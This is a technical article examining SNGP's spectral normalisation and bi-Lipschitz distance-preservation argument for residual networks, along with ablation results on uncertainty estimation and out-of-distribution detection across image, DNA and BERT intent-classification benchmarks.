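SNGP limits the weights of a residual network to keep different inputs apart in feature space. A short proof supports this idea under conditions that the image networks in the published experiments do not meet.

### The two-sided bound

A function $h$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ satisfies $\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. The smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which $h$ can stretch a distance. The bi-Lipschitz condition adds a lower limit:

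$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2 < \infty.$$

The tightest bi-Lipschitz constants for a square matrix are its smallest and largest singular values. The map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (3x_1, 0.5x_2)$ triples distances along one axis and halves them along the other, so $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 3$.

The upper bound prevents oversensitivity. Without it, faint noise could move a familiar photograph's features far from the training features, and the GP would assign it high variance. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, which an upper bound alone cannot do because a constant function satisfies any upper bound.

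With a lower bound, inputs far from the data have high variance. In the earlier example with one training point, the variance reached 0.98 of its maximum at a feature distance of 2. If $L_1 = 0.5$, every input at least 4 units from the training input has at least that variance. Liu and colleagues use the same step in their proof that SNGP's predictions become uniform far from the data.

### Why small residual branches preserve distance

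A residual block outputs $h(x) = x + f(x)$. Suppose the branch $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < 1$. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound directly:

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le \|x-x'\| + \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For the lower bound, write the input difference as the output difference minus the branch difference:

$$\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| + \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| + \alpha\,\|x-x'\|.$$

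Moving the last term to the left gives $(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\|$. The shortcut passes the difference $x-x'$ on unchanged, and the branch can cancel at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it.

The output of one block is the input of the next, so the factors multiply. After $B$ blocks,

$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Neither factor can be improved without further assumptions, because $f(x) = -\alpha x$ attains the lower one and $f(x) = \alpha x$ attains the upper one. Liu and colleagues state the result for $\alpha \leq 1$, but at $\alpha = 1$ the lower factor is zero, and a residual block with the branch $f(x) = -x$ maps every input to the same point.

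The proof depends on the shortcut. Without shortcuts, limiting the weights does not prevent collapse, since weights of zero satisfy every limit. Liu and colleagues also applied spectral normalisation to a network for bacterial DNA, which had one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and dense layers. The proposition does not cover this network because it has no shortcuts.

### Power iteration and the rescaling rule

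The proposition applies only if training keeps each branch's Lipschitz constant below 1. A layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value, because ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The Lipschitz constant of a branch with several such layers is at most the product of their weight matrices' spectral norms.

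Computing singular values exactly after every update would be slow, so SNGP estimates the largest one by power iteration. For each weight matrix, the algorithm starts from a vector $u$ and computes

$$v = \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \|Wv\|, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}.$$

Each round of power iteration amplifies the component of $v$ along the direction that $W$ stretches most. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose spectral norm is 3, starting from equal components gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two.

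The training algorithm then applies the rescaling rule

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} cW/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c,\\ W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.95$, a matrix with an estimated norm of 3 is scaled down to about a third, and one with an estimated norm of 0.5 is unchanged. Because $v$ has length one, $\hat\lambda$ never exceeds the true norm, so any error leaves the rescaled matrix with a norm slightly above $c$. In the example, rescaling after a single round leaves a true norm of 0.995 instead of 0.95. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. Implementations usually keep $u$ from one step to the next, which improves the estimate because the weights change little between steps.

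Convolutions are harder to control. Some implementations flatten the filter into an ordinary matrix, whose norm can differ from the convolution's. For example, the filter $(1,1,1)$ has a norm of 1.73 when flattened, but convolving with it triples a constant signal. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to its variation across a batch, can also change a layer's effective norm after the weights have met the limit.

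### How weak the guarantee is

The two-moons network and the wide residual network that Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR both have 12 residual blocks. The table gives the guaranteed factors for 12 blocks. Its last column shows how far apart two inputs must be for the lower factor to guarantee a feature distance of at least 2.

| $\alpha$ | Lower factor | Upper factor | Input distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
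| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 8,192 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-12}$ | 2,213 | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |

A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so no two photographs are more than 55.4 units apart. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the guaranteed minimum feature distance between the two most different images is 0.0135. The RBF kernel at that distance is 0.9999, so the two images could be practically identical to the GP without violating the guarantee. The upper factor is also loose, since $\alpha = 0.9$ allows a change of 0.001 in the input to move the features by 2.2 units. $\alpha$ would have to be 0.056 or less to guarantee that the 12 blocks keep at least half of every distance.

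These are worst cases, because a distance shrinks by the full factor only if every block pushes the two feature vectors straight towards each other as strongly as allowed. If every branch with $\alpha = 0.5$ instead moved them at right angles to their difference, the distance would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}$ per block, or 3.8 over 12 blocks. Trained branches do not move in random directions, however, because ordinary training encourages feature collapse, so how well a particular network preserves distance has to be measured.

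### The choice of c

Liu and colleagues set $c = 6$ for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, $c = 10$ for the DNA network and $c = 0.95$ for BERT. In BERT, they normalised only one dense layer after the transformer blocks.

A bound of 6 does not satisfy the proposition's premise. It permits the branch $f(x) = -x$, so there is no positive lower factor. Even if each branch contained only one weight matrix, the upper factor over 12 blocks would be $7^{12}$, about 14 billion. Each branch of a wide residual network contains two convolutions, so the product of their bounds is 36.

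Liu and colleagues do not claim strict preservation for their networks and call it "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible because the features usually have fewer dimensions than the input, and undesirable because a small $c$ shrinks each block towards the identity, which limits what the network can learn. With $\alpha = 0.05$, two images one unit apart can be at most 1.8 units apart after 12 blocks, even if they belong to different classes. A large $c$ lets the network separate them further but gives up the lower bound.

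In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) trained SNGP on CIFAR-10 under a strict limit, with $c$ below 1 and no batch normalisation, so that the bounds would hold within its residual components. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent at $c = 0.95$ and 62.7 per cent at $c = 0.35$. Liu and colleagues reached 95.7 per cent with $c = 6$ and batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation probably explains part of that gap, but not the drop between the two smaller values of $c$.

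Liu and colleagues recommend trying values of $c$ such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest that retains the original network's accuracy. In their experiments, they chose both $c$ and the amplitude by the log score on validation data. Neither procedure tests the network on unfamiliar inputs.

### The loss of dimensions

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from $n$-dimensional space to a space with fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and one-to-one, and its inverse is continuous. By a classical theorem of topology, no such function can map a space to one with fewer dimensions.

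They also give a more concrete argument, using a wide residual network that turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR photograph into 640 features. At any image where the network is differentiable, at least 2,432 independent directions leave the features unchanged to first order. Consider a path that starts from one image and takes $n$ steps of length $\varepsilon$, each along such a direction and never doubling back. The path covers a distance of order $n\varepsilon$, but the features change only by order $n\varepsilon^2$, because each step has only a second-order effect. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover about one unit and change the features by an amount of order 0.01, while ten thousand steps of 0.0001 cover the same distance and change them by an amount of order 0.0001. Shorter steps shrink the feature change in this way whatever the value of $c$.

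The theorem concerns all points in the input space, but real photographs occupy only a small part of it. A map that reduces dimension can still preserve distances within that part, just as projecting three-dimensional space onto a plane preserves distances between points already in the plane. Liu and colleagues use this idea to defend approximate preservation. The defence is weaker for OOD inputs, which may lie outside that part of the space.

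### A partial defence for images

Smith and colleagues suggest that convolutional residual networks roughly preserve the low-frequency part of the distance between images. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail.

Residual image networks usually reduce resolution with strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second pixel in each direction. Discarding every second pixel turns both the row $1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0$ and a row of six ones into $1, 1, 1$. Slowly varying patterns survive. After two such reductions, the feature map can represent only the lowest quarter of the original frequencies, so Smith and colleagues ask whether residual blocks preserve differences in that band.

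Their argument follows each operation in the branch:

- A convolution multiplies every frequency by its own factor and does not move content between frequencies.
- Batch normalisation rescales a whole channel and shifts its mean.
- ReLU sets some pixels to zero, which mixes frequencies.

If two images differ mainly in the low-frequency band, mixing should move more of the difference out of that band than into it, and ReLU should shrink the low-frequency difference. When the convolutions also contract distances, the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the low-frequency distance after the block.

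The theorem requires the low band to contain more of the difference than any other band of equal width, at every ReLU. This condition is too weak. Suppose the inputs are the row $(2.8, 1, -0.8, 1)$ and a row of four zeros, and the low band contains only the mean. The means differ by 1, and every other frequency has an amplitude of at most 0.9, so the low band dominates. ReLU turns the first row into $(2.8, 1, 0, 1)$, which has a mean of 1.2. A branch that applies ReLU and multiplies by $-5/6$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, yet the block's output has a mean of $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as for the row of zeros, so the low-frequency difference is lost. A valid theorem would need the low frequencies to dominate more strongly or the branch to be smaller.

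Smith and colleagues trained small wide residual networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. For each block, they measured how often the branch reduced the low-frequency difference.

| Bound $c$ | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
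| No normalisation | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The property was common even though the theorem's condition often failed. Low frequencies dominated in 86 per cent of cases at the input, but in only 18 to 54 per cent at the later feature maps. Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were consistent with these findings.

The last row weakens the case for spectral normalisation. Networks without it had the property almost as often as those with $c = 6$, so ordinary training and the architecture may account for most of the effect. The test is also lenient, because a branch passes even if it shrinks the difference by only 1 per cent. Such a branch could still cancel nearly all of the difference that the shortcut carries. Smith and colleagues observed that networks with $c$ above 1 violated the property early in training and mostly satisfied it later, but had no theoretical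 explanation.

They also searched directly for collapsed pairs, which are images far apart in pixels but close in features. Their algorithm repeatedly changes an image in a random direction, after removing the part of each step that would alter the distance between its features and those of the original. It found such pairs in an ordinary network, even when restricted to low-frequency changes. Inserting a filter after every block to remove high frequencies made the low-frequency search fail, but accuracy fell substantially.

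The evidence therefore suggests that distances between natural images are roughly preserved, but it gives no guarantee for arbitrary pairs of inputs. The *probly* documentation still describes the features of a spectrally normalised residual network as "approximately bi-Lipschitz". If the network reduces the dimension, this can hold only for a limited set of inputs.

### The gradient penalty in DUQ

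Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), an earlier single-pass method, regulates sensitivity through the training loss. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give each class a centre in feature space. An RBF kernel turns the distance from an input's features to the centre of class $c$ into a score $K_c$ between 0 and 1. The model predicts the class with the highest score and reports high uncertainty when all the scores are low. During training, it adds the penalty

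$$\lambda\,\Bigl(\bigl\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\bigr\|^2 - 1\Bigr)^2.$$

The gradient measures how fast the total score changes with the input. The two-sided penalty discourages both large gradients and gradients near zero. A one-sided version penalises only squared norms above 1, which limits oversensitivity but permits a constant function. On the two moons dataset, DUQ with the one-sided penalty remained confident in patches away from the data, as it did with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, it was confident only near the data.

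The two-sided penalty does not enforce a bi-Lipschitz condition either. Suppose that near the training data the total score equals $x_1$ and does not depend on $x_2$. The gradient, $(1, 0)$, has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though the model is insensitive to $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the gradient, and they call their explanation of its success speculative. The penalty also applies only at the training inputs, whereas spectral normalisation limits the weights and so applies at every input.

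The penalty's benefit depends on the task. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD set, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. With FashionMNIST as the training set and handwritten digits as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.932 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Computing the penalty increased the time per training epoch from 27 to 103 seconds, almost as long as an epoch takes for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

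*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on larger tasks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. The researchers suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, after which they could train the whole network with careful tuning. Liu and colleagues tested the gradient penalty with a GP output layer and also found that it could make deep residual networks unstable. On CIFAR-100 with house numbers as the OOD set, the penalty and GP layer together had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.846 for SNGP.

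Forcing a network to stay sensitive to its inputs also has a drawback, whichever method is used. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a medical classifier whose label depends only on $x_1$. An extreme value of $x_2$ should trigger a warning if $x_2$ is another medical measurement, but the classifier can safely ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so training on them cannot distinguish the two, and a lower bound on sensitivity makes the network retain the irrelevant variable too.

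### Layers with certified bounds

Spectral normalisation often restricts a branch more than its bound requires. Consider two successive matrices with diagonal entries $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of their norms is also 1, but together they multiply every vector by 0.1. A network that keeps the product of norms below a limit may therefore use only a fraction of the flexibility that the limit allows.

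Wang and colleagues designed a network called BiLipNet that avoids much of this waste. Its nonlinear layers $F$ satisfy the upper bound $\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le \nu\|x-x'\|$ and a condition called strong monotonicity,

$$\langle F(x)-F(x'),\, x-x' \rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|x-x'\|^2, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The inner product on the left is at most $\|F(x)-F(x')\|\,\|x-x'\|$. Dividing both sides by $\|x-x'\|$ gives $\|F(x)-F(x')\| \ge \mu\|x-x'\|$, the lower Lipschitz bound.

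Each layer has the form $\mu x + H(x)$, where $H$ is a multilayer network whose hidden layers all connect directly to the input and output. One matrix inequality constrains all the weights in $H$ jointly, which gives tighter bounds than multiplying separate norms. Training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed formula converts them into weights that satisfy the inequality, so power iteration and rescaling aren't needed.

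A strongly monotone layer cannot turn the difference between two inputs by 90 degrees or more. BiLipNet therefore alternates these layers with orthogonal ones, which can rotate or reflect the features without changing any distance. The complete network's lower bound is the product of the layers' $\mu$ values, and its upper bound is the product of their $\nu$ values. For layers of equal width, BiLipNet has about 1.5 times as many parameters as a deep spectrally normalised network.

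Wang and colleagues compared SNGP with BiLipNet on the two moons dataset, giving both three-layer models the same lower and upper Lipschitz bounds, $(1-c)^3$ and $(1+c)^3$. At $c = 0.1$, BiLipNet separated the training points from the OOD cluster, but SNGP did not fully separate them. Raising $c$ to 0.9 barely changed SNGP's uncertainty surface.

For CIFAR, the BiLipNet model replaced each of SNGP's three groups of four residual blocks with a BiLipNet component that had the same bounds, $(1-c)^4$ and $(1+c)^4$. Both models kept a GP output layer.

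| Data and $c$ | SNGP accuracy | BiLipNet accuracy | SNGP ECE | BiLipNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.95 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.65 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.35 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.95 | 36.9% | 51.0% | 0.131 | 0.230 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.65 | 33.0% | 55.2% | 0.117 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.35 | 26.5% | 54.4% | 0.101 | 0.194 |

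BiLipNet was more accurate than SNGP at every setting. On CIFAR-10, BiLipNet at $c = 0.35$ was more accurate than SNGP at $c = 0.95$. The upper bound of each component is 18.6 times the lower at $c = 0.35$, and 2.3 million times the lower at $c = 0.95$. Much of the accuracy that SNGP loses at small $c$ therefore comes from the way spectral normalisation enforces the bounds. BiLipNet's calibration was better than SNGP's on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was nearly twice as high.

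*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents another design that builds both bounds into the network, and uses it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty.

BiLipNet's certified bounds hold within each component, but by the theorem about dimensions, any layer that reduces the dimension between or after the components still has no lower bound. Its best CIFAR-10 accuracy, 86.7 per cent, is 9 points below that of the usual SNGP with $c = 6$. The CIFAR comparison covers accuracy, calibration and log loss, but not OOD detection, so it does not show whether tighter control of distances helps a classifier recognise unfamiliar photographs.

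## How much each part contributes in experiments

The GP output layer and spectral normalisation can each work without the other, so an experiment can measure what each one adds. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper complained that the submission had no such ablation, but the published papers include one. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of each network: the ordinary network (DNN), one with only spectral normalisation (DNN-SN), one with only the GP layer (DNN-GP), and one with both (SNGP). Their figures are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

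### Results on images

The first table comes from the 2022 paper. The CIFAR networks are 28-layer wide residual networks, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence. SVHN, the Street View House Numbers collection, is the far OOD set. The corrupted images are test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five intensities.

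| Training data and measure | DNN | DNN-SN | DNN-GP | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC against CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
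| CIFAR-10, ECE on corrupted images | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE on corrupted images | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet, ECE on corrupted images | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.045 |

Most of the improvement comes from the GP layer. It raises the AUROC against SVHN by 0.018 for the CIFAR-10 network and by 0.036 for the CIFAR-100 network, while spectral normalisation alone changes neither figure by more than 0.001. Adding normalisation to the GP layer lowers the AUROC by 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and raises it by 0.011 for CIFAR-100. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the 0.011 gain is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the GP layer's 0.036 gain is about 3.9 standard errors. On near OOD inputs, the largest gain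 from either change is only 0.009. Accuracy on clean images differs by less than half a percentage point among the four versions of each network.

The GP layer also accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Some of it probably comes from the tuned amplitude, which acts much like a temperature. The comparison does not include an ordinary network with a tuned temperature, so it cannot separate the benefit of responding to distance from the training data from that of tuning overall confidence.

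On ImageNet, normalisation without the GP layer more than doubled the ECE on clean images but reduced it on corrupted ones. A general drop in confidence would have this effect, because the ordinary network is roughly calibrated on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones. If the model has a GP layer, tuning that layer's amplitude can correct such a drop.

Normalisation made a clearer difference on one easy OOD set, a collection of texture photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC of the GP version from 0.946 to 0.959. However, the Mahalanobis distance on the unmodified network's features reached an AUROC of 0.994 on the same set.

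The GP layer's apparent benefit also depends on the choice of score. With the Dempster–Shafer score, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rises from 0.954 for the ordinary network to 0.984 for DNN-GP, a larger gain than with confidence. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, adding the GP layer lowers AUROC with the same score from 0.804 to 0.782.

These results provide little evidence about the value of a true bi-Lipschitz constraint, because the bound of 6 in these networks does not enforce one. They are consistent with Smith and colleagues' finding that networks without normalisation preserved low-frequency differences about as often as networks with that bound. The bound is also too loose for the ablation to settle another NeurIPS reviewer's doubt about the principle itself. The reviewer argued that deep networks are powerful because they transform the input space, which seems to conflict with preserving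 its distances.

The gradient penalty from DUQ did worse than no constraint. Adding it to the GP network lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.964 to 0.939 and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.034 to 0.112.

### The 2020 results

Spectral normalisation plays a much larger role in the 2020 paper's experiments. The paper's OOD figures use the Dempster–Shafer score and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which summarises what fraction of flagged inputs are truly OOD as the threshold varies. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test.

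| Training data and measure, 2020 | DNN | DNN-SN | DNN-GP | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUPR against SVHN | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, AUPR against CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, AUPR against SVHN | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, AUPR against CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
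| CIFAR-10, ECE on corrupted images | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE on corrupted images | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 |

For the CIFAR-100 network, the two modifications improve OOD detection only when combined. For the CIFAR-10 network, each modification alone makes calibration slightly worse, but together they improve it. In these results, the GP layer appears to need normalisation, whereas in the 2022 results it appears to work almost as well without it.

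The ECE of DNN-GP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.175 to 0.100 between the papers, although both define ECE the same way, so the different OOD measures do not explain the disagreement. The GP layer also changed. In 2020 Liu and colleagues fixed the amplitude at 1, estimated the precision matrix with a moving average and sampled the logits. In 2022 they tuned the amplitude, computed the matrix exactly for CIFAR and used the mean-field formula. The tuned amplitude is the most likely cause because it directly controls how much the variance lowers the confidence, but no published run isolates its effect. Other parts of the set-up must have changed too, since the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.9 to 79.0 per cent.

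The 2020 AUPR of 0.781 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network looks unreliable. Every other method in that paper separates SVHN more easily from CIFAR-10 than from CIFAR-100, but the ordinary network scores 0.781 for CIFAR-10 and 0.882 for CIFAR-100. If the 0.781 were correct, spectral normalisation alone would raise the AUPR by 0.193. In the 2022 results, which also use the Dempster–Shafer score, normalisation alone raises the AUROC by only 0.004.

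### An independent test of calibration under shift

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested SNGP alongside other single-pass methods, including DUQ and DDU. They argue that OOD detection is too weak a test because a detector can do well without any information about the classifier's performance. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 blurred photographs correctly. If all 100 receive the same high uncertainty and sharp photographs receive low uncertainty, the score separates blurred from sharp images perfectly but cannot distinguish the 30 errors from the 70 correct labels.

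They therefore measured how well the uncertainty tracks the model's performance as images gradually move away from the training distribution. They used synthetic corruptions for image classification. They also extended the methods to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and tested them on corrupted street photographs and on scenes from a driving simulator. The baselines were deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax probabilities.

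The single-pass methods detected OOD inputs well, but most were poorly calibrated under shift. SNGP was the only one consistently better calibrated than the softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues also varied the regularisation meant to prevent feature collapse, and found that for some techniques its strength correlated only weakly with OOD detection and calibration. SNGP's advantage therefore need not come from its constraint on the hidden layers, which agrees with the 2022 ablation.

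Their explanation of the weak link starts with the choice of metric. Spectral normalisation relies on straight-line distance between inputs, and it is hard to know whether any fixed distance suits high-dimensional data. Some methods avoid choosing a metric by training the features to retain more information about the input. MIR, for example, adds a decoder that must reconstruct the input from a hidden layer, so the network must keep some information that it doesn't need to predict the labels.

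### Ensembles and data augmentation

Liu and colleagues compared a single SNGP network with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The SNGP network was better at detecting SVHN images as out-of-distribution (OOD), with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.947 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 against 0.812 when trained on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was better on near-OOD inputs, with 0.914 against 0.902 for CIFAR-10 and 0.814 against 0.798 for CIFAR-100. It was also more accurate, by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

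An ensemble of SNGP networks combines most of these advantages. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.967 against SVHN and 0.920 against CIFAR-100, and its ECE on corrupted images was 0.042, less than half that of a single SNGP network. An ensemble of DNN-GP networks had almost the same results (0.970, 0.920 and 0.041), so normalisation again added little.

Averaging several predictions usually lowers confidence, so combining methods can help overconfident networks but make well-calibrated ones underconfident. On ImageNet, the ECE rose from 0.013 for one SNGP network to 0.039 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, adding Monte Carlo dropout to SNGP raised the ECE from 0.030 to 0.128.

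AugMix, a data augmentation method, trains the network on blends of randomly distorted copies of each image, which teaches it to keep those copies close together in feature space. Spectral normalisation instead applies the same limit in every direction, whether or not a change in that direction alters what the picture shows. Augmentation uses human knowledge of which changes matter, but its effect is assured only near the augmented training images.

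| Network | CIFAR-10, AUROC against SVHN | CIFAR-10, AUROC against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| DNN with AugMix | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.814 |
| DNN-GP | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| DNN-GP with AugMix | 0.978 | 0.927 | 0.855 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| SNGP with AugMix | 0.976 | 0.925 | 0.870 |

Liu and colleagues reason that if augmentation improves distances in feature space, it should help a network with a GP layer. It does, but it helps the ordinary network almost as much. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, AugMix adds 0.012 to the AUROC of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.014 to that of DNN-GP. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 0.015 and 0.020. Generally better features would explain the gains in both networks, without distance playing a special role.

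They also expected augmentation to make normalisation less necessary, and they report that the gap between DNN-GP and SNGP shrinks with AugMix. But for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the gap grows from 0.011 to 0.015, although both gaps are within the reported spread.

Augmentation raises the ordinary network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 by 0.030, more than three times the gain from the GP layer. It also reduces the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 0.035, compared with 0.099 for SNGP alone, but on corrupted CIFAR-100 images SNGP has the lower ECE, at 0.060 compared with 0.131 for the ordinary network with augmentation.

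### Results on bacterial DNA

In the DNA experiment, the network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect sequences from 60 classes that biologists had discovered in other years. The AUROC was 0.640 for the ordinary network, 0.658 with normalisation, 0.654 with the GP layer and 0.672 with both. The separate gains of 0.018 and 0.014 add up to the combined gain of 0.032. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 0.671. Even at 0.672, an unfamiliar sequence receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one only about two times in three.

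Here normalisation contributes at least as much as the GP layer, but probably not by preserving distances, because this network has no shortcuts. Normalisation also raised accuracy from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent and cut the ECE from 0.049 to 0.025. These gains look more like ordinary regularisation, which reduces overfitting and can improve all three measures together.

### What the BERT experiment tested

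The only transformer ablation in the two papers uses CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. The network learns to sort sentences into 150 intents, such as different banking or travel requests, and should be uncertain about sentences that fit none of them. Liu and colleagues took BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on this task.

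| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 96.5% | 0.024 | 3.559 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| DNN-SN | 95.4% | 0.037 | 3.565 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| DNN-GP | 95.9% | 0.075 | 3.594 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 1.218 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of ten DNNs | 97.5% | 0.013 | 1.062 | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| SNGP ensemble | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.973 | 0.910 |

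Both modifications appear to matter here. Normalisation alone adds 0.025 to the AUROC, the GP layer alone 0.044, and the two together 0.072. One SNGP network matches the ensemble of ten to within the reported spread. Calibration improves only when the two modifications are combined, since either one alone raises the ECE.

The language results appear to date from earlier experiments than the image results, so comparing the two ablations does not establish that normalisation helps language models more than image models. The CLINC figures for these four versions are identical in the 2020 and 2022 papers, while almost all the CIFAR figures changed. In the earlier experiments, the GP layer also needed normalisation on CIFAR-100. With the later GP layer, DNN-GP might have come closer to SNGP on CLINC as well.

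The training schedules may also have affected the comparison. The appendix gives 40 epochs for SNGP and 150 for the original BERT model, and SNGP's learning rate is half as large. It gives no separate schedule for DNN-SN or DNN-GP. Long fine-tuning on a small data set tends to make a network overconfident. If the two partial versions were also trained for 150 epochs, SNGP's shorter training could explain some of its advantage, including the drop in log loss from about 3.6 to 1.2.

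Whether the result says anything about attention depends on which weights Liu and colleagues normalised. The main text describes spectral normalisation of the hidden layers, and the advice on settings mentions the dense layers of a transformer. But according to the experimental details in both papers, they normalised only the pooler. BERT adds a special classification token to each sentence, and the pooler is a dense layer that processes this token's final vector $z$ after all 12 transformer blocks:

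$$h = \tanh(Wz + b).$$

They left the transformer blocks alone because they found that pretrained BERT already preserved distances well enough and that further regularisation might harm its predictions and calibration. They attribute the distance preservation to BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words from their context, but give no distance measurements with the claim.

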